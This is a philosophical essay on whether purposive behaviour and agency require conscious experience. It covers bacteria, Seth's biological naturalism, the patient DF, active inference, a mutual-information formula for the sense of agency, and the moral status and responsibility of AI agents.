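The argument depends on an ambiguity in "matters". Water matters to a houseplant because the plant will die without it, but that is no reason to think the plant minds being dry. If an end can matter in this way, an organism can be concerned with it without feeling that concern. If an end matters to an organism only when the organism minds about it, then a bacterium swims for the sake of sugar only if it minds about sugar, and enactivists need some evidence that it does.

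The biochemist Nick Lane thinks that even bacteria may have a physical basis for feeling, a proposal the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A bacterium's metabolism maintains a voltage across its membrane, and Lane suggests that this voltage provides a single reading of how the cell is faring in its surroundings. But such a reading need not be felt, as a car's fuel gauge illustrates. Enactivists who want to count the bacterium as an agent have a stronger argument if they appeal to its needs rather than to feeling.

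A better reason to think that feeling matters is that the rats had to taste sucrose again before they pressed less for it. Disgust at the taste may be how a rat's planning accounts for what is bad for its body. But the small modelled animal choosing between patches of ground reversed its choice when its preferences changed, and its equations had no term for feeling. Feelings may therefore set a rat's goals without being necessary for every system that has goals.

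### Seth's case for tying consciousness to life

Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His positive case has roughly this form:

1. What people consciously perceive is the content of their brains' best guesses about the causes of their sensations.
2. The most basic of these guesses are about the body, and help to keep it alive.
3. The work of staying alive goes on at every level down to the single cell, so nobody can cleanly separate the guessing from the living material that does it.
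4. So consciousness probably depends on life.

In support of premise 2, Seth points out that experiences differ in ways that fit their functions. Vision helps an animal find out what is there, and visual experience presents objects arranged in space. Guesses about the state of the body help the animal regulate its body, and emotions feel good or bad. For premise 3, he cites evidence that neurons may sometimes fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them. A neuron's signals may therefore help to maintain the neuron, whereas a program does nothing to maintain the chip it runs on.

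Seth says his case is not watertight. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Premise 3 also leaves a gap even if it is true. Neurons might signal and maintain themselves by the same process although experience depends only on the signals, just as a candle gives light and heat by the same burning although a person reading by it needs only the light.

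Even if Seth is right, it doesn't follow that purposive behaviour needs experience. Both might require life without either requiring the other. Seth suggests only that AI systems might be restricted to a weak form of agency, because people impose their goals on them, whereas the goals of living things arise within them. He also thinks that life can exist without consciousness, so an organism with its own goals might feel nothing.

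### Action without awareness

*Expecting some Action* (Nave, Deane and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient, known as DF, with brain damage that affects her vision. When she faces a slot like that of a letter box, she has no visual awareness of its size or shape. She cannot show its width with her hands, or hold up a letter at the matching angle. But if someone asks her to post the letter, she puts it through the slot easily.

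DF might have an experience of the slot that she can't report. She can't indicate its size or angle in either words or gestures, even while looking at it, so a lack of words or a bad memory can't explain the failure. An experience that influenced only the posting movement would be consistent with everything she does, though there is no evidence of one. Nave and colleagues claim only that DF's visual experience changed radically, not that she has none. Her case is still good evidence that something can guide an action without the agent being aware of it.

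The case is much weaker evidence that an agent could manage without any experience. DF heard the request and presumably knew that she was posting a letter. The angle of the slot affected how she turned her wrist, but not what she was trying to do. The same applies to the experiments Nave and colleagues also cite, in which people with normal vision point at or reach for targets they don't consciously perceive.

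It is less clear that experience is absent in habitual behaviour. Semler points out that people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. But a driver who can't remember braking at the last junction may have experienced it and immediately forgotten. An experimenter could ask drivers at random moments what they had just done, then compare their answers with what they remembered at the end of the journey. If they usually knew at the time, their later ignorance would be due to forgetting. Even if they didn't know, they were presumably aware of driving somewhere.

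### Purposes defined by what they do

Semler also argues more generally, without relying on unusual patients or forgetful drivers, that beliefs and desires need not involve experience. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps to explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to have that belief. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any longing for it. The main theories define belief without mentioning experience, by what it represents, the behaviour it helps to make sense of, or its causes and effects. The standard theory of desire also leaves experience out, defining desire by how it combines with belief to produce action.

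Some theories do tie desire to pleasure. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself.

Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, though, and their unfelt beliefs and desires might depend on that. Similarly, banknotes would not exist if there had never been banks, even though a banknote can lie in a drawer for years. Thea, for example, might want the marker only because she would feel bad if her lesson failed. Semler replies that Thea's further desire to share her knowledge need not come with a feeling either, but allows that the chain of desires might end in some feeling of fulfilment.

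If functional definitions are correct, they close this gap, because any state that plays the right functional role is a desire, whatever system it is in. Opponents of these definitions have to explain what experience contributes to acting for an end. When an agent rejects a train ticket because it predicts a missed connection, the prediction and the goal of arriving explain the choice. Any anxiety the agent felt about the connection would add to the explanation only if it affected what the agent did, and a functional account could include that effect too.

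### Experience as the product of a self-model

Some supporters of active inference think instead that experience arises from a sufficiently rich model of action consequences. Nave and colleagues quote Friston's 2018 proposal that a system is conscious if its model reaches far into the future, covers actions the system doesn't take, and includes the system itself and its future needs. *E. coli* breaks down stored glycogen when it runs short of glucose, whereas a person can make a sandwich in the morning because she expects to be hungry in the afternoon.

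The proposal has no obvious threshold, since one model can predict slightly further ahead than another. Friston and his co-authors accepted in 2020 that this would make consciousness a vague concept.

Nave and colleagues argue that minimising expected free energy is not enough for experience. A creature must also know what options its situation offers. For example, a diner who sees a dessert trolley may want the cake, remember that she meant to avoid sugar, and stop to think. She can consider several possible futures, compare them with her appetite and her longer-term aims, and choose which to examine further. Nave and colleagues think a sea turtle might be able to do something like this but a bacterium almost certainly can't.

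Those who connect experience with planning cite the patient DF. She can match her hand to the angle of a slot when posting a letter, but she doesn't post it unless someone prompts her. When given grey objects with no helpful context, she often failed to grip them in a way that suited their use. She seems to have lost the ability to use shape in new plans along with her visual awareness of shape.

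But the same brain damage might have removed two separate abilities, so the case doesn't show that this sort of planning produces experience. Nave and colleagues themselves say that information has to be available to the creature "in some elusive sense". A chess program also examines several possible futures and selects which to examine further, but it is unclear whether its options are available to it in that sense.

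If they are right, some purposive behaviour occurs without experience. The small animal that moves because it predicts warmth doesn't need to inspect its options and weigh them against longer-term aims, so on their account its choice doesn't require experience.

### A formula for the sense of agency

*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* offers a mathematical definition of the feeling of authorship. Since a strange particle cannot infer that it is the agent of its actions, the paper adds a second level. Lower-level internal states, μ, encode beliefs about the world, and higher-level states encode beliefs about μ. The higher level can then represent how μ and the system's actions, *a*, go together. The strength of the sense of agency is

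D[Q(μ, a) ‖ Q(μ)Q(a)]

Q(μ, a) is the probability that the system assigns to each combination of internal state and action. Q(μ)Q(a) is the probability that it would assign if it treated the two as unrelated. The divergence between them is the *mutual information* of state and action, which is roughly how much one reveals about the other under the probabilities the system assigns.

Suppose a robot has two internal states, "left" and "right", and its arm moves left or right. Each state and each movement occurs half the time. If the robot believes that state and movement match 90 per cent of the time, it assigns a probability of 0.45 to each matching combination and 0.05 to each mismatch. If state and movement were unrelated, all four combinations would have a probability of 0.25.

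0.9 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 0.37

The result would be 0.69 if the robot believed that they always matched, and 0 if it believed they were unrelated. If the robot believed that they matched 90 per cent of the time, the result would still be 0.37 even if a coin toss actually controlled the arm. The formula therefore allows for a mistaken sense of agency.

The paper predicts that this quantity will correlate with people's behaviour when they have to work out which of several squares on a screen they control. But mutual information doesn't distinguish causing a movement from merely expecting it. A physiotherapist might tell a patient exactly how she is about to move his arm, then move it. His expectations would match the movements perfectly, but he wouldn't feel that he was moving his arm.

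Even if a formula accurately tracked the feeling in humans, that would not show that every system it applied to had the feeling. A lift controller might record its own commands and the lift's movements, estimate how often they match, and call an engineer when the estimate falls. The controller would have something like a formal sense of agency, but that gives us very little reason to think it feels in charge of the lift. The paper draws the connection with experience only on the assumption that experience is related to the information in a system's beliefs. It also distinguishes the sense of agency from agency itself, and suggests that a system without the second level might have experiences but no feeling of being an agent.

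### Purposes without experience in machines

Barandiaran and Almendros report a widespread academic consensus that language models are not conscious, and complain that philosophers and companies often assume without argument that the models are agents. Anyone who accepts both views thinks that agency can exist without experience.

A machine could have purposes without experience only if three conditions were met. First, its predictions would have to guide what it does. The simulated agents meet this condition because their programmers built them to, and editing the predictions in Astra's maze program would test whether a language-model agent meets it. Second, acting on such predictions would have to be enough for acting for an end, even without felt concern. Third, experience would have to depend on something the machine lacks. Seth holds that it depends on life. Nave and colleagues emphasise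 a body whose changing needs alter which opportunities stand out, so that a hungry person notices the fridge and a tired one notices the sofa.

Different views of purpose and experience therefore give different verdicts on a program that chooses by predicted consequences.

| What purpose requires | What experience requires | Verdict on the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on predicted consequences | Life | Purposes without experience |
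| Acting on predicted consequences | A deep enough self-model | Purposes, and perhaps experience |
| Felt concern | Life | Neither |
| Self-maintenance | Either of the above | No purposes, whether or not it has experience |

The claim that such a program has purposes is easier to defend than the claim that it has no experience. Researchers can test whether predictions guide its choices, but they have no agreed test for experience in a machine. Asking a language model doesn't help much, because it learned from text in which people say "I decided" and "I wanted", so it might describe a sense of agency without having one. DF, by contrast, might have an experience that she can't report.

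### Moral status and responsibility

A system has *moral status* if people ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. Many philosophers base moral status on consciousness, and Seth warns that conscious machines might suffer in ways nobody recognises. Seth reports that Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues raised the possibility in 2024 that frustrating an AI system's interests or preferences is ethically problematic even if the system is unconscious.

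How people treat the dead gives some support to this. A family may bury a woman by the sea because she wanted it, although she will never feel anything about where she lies. But she once cared about it, while an unconscious machine would never have cared in that way. Basing moral status on agency would also include too much if acting on predicted consequences were enough, because switching off the simulated Pong player during a rally would then wrong it. Anyone who bases moral status on agency therefore needs a more demanding kind of agency, perhaps one with lasting aims that the system has made its own.

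Moral responsibility raises a separate problem. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing, and argues that they could not be moral agents. Being responsible for hurting someone requires understanding what inflicting pain means, which in turn requires having felt pain. On this view, an algorithm cannot value anything, even if it has a weighted list of "values". If a robot carries a stranger's shopping, the strain on the stranger's arms is not its reason for helping, because it does not care about that strain.

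Véliz's condition about pain seems too strict. A person born unable to feel physical pain can understand that breaking someone's arm is wrong, and other people would rightly blame him for doing it. He has presumably felt fear and grief, though, so his case doesn't show that a being with no feelings could be responsible. Semler argues that such a being could be responsible if it had moral concepts, understood them and responded to moral reasons. She thinks a system can possess a concept without feeling anything, by using the concept in sufficiently sophisticated ways.

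Véliz also says that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. That no longer fits language-model agents very well. If a user tells an agent that a folder contains the only copy of her results, the agent may decide not to delete it. Véliz could still say that losing the results doesn't matter to the agent, and Semler's functional account gives Véliz no reason to think it does.

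One can agree with Véliz about responsibility and still think that systems without feelings act. Toddlers act, as Semler notes, but they lack moral concepts and so are not moral agents. Their parents may have to pay for what they break. If an agent without feelings deleted the folder to free up space, it might have acted for a purpose, but on Véliz's view the people who built or deployed it would be responsible.
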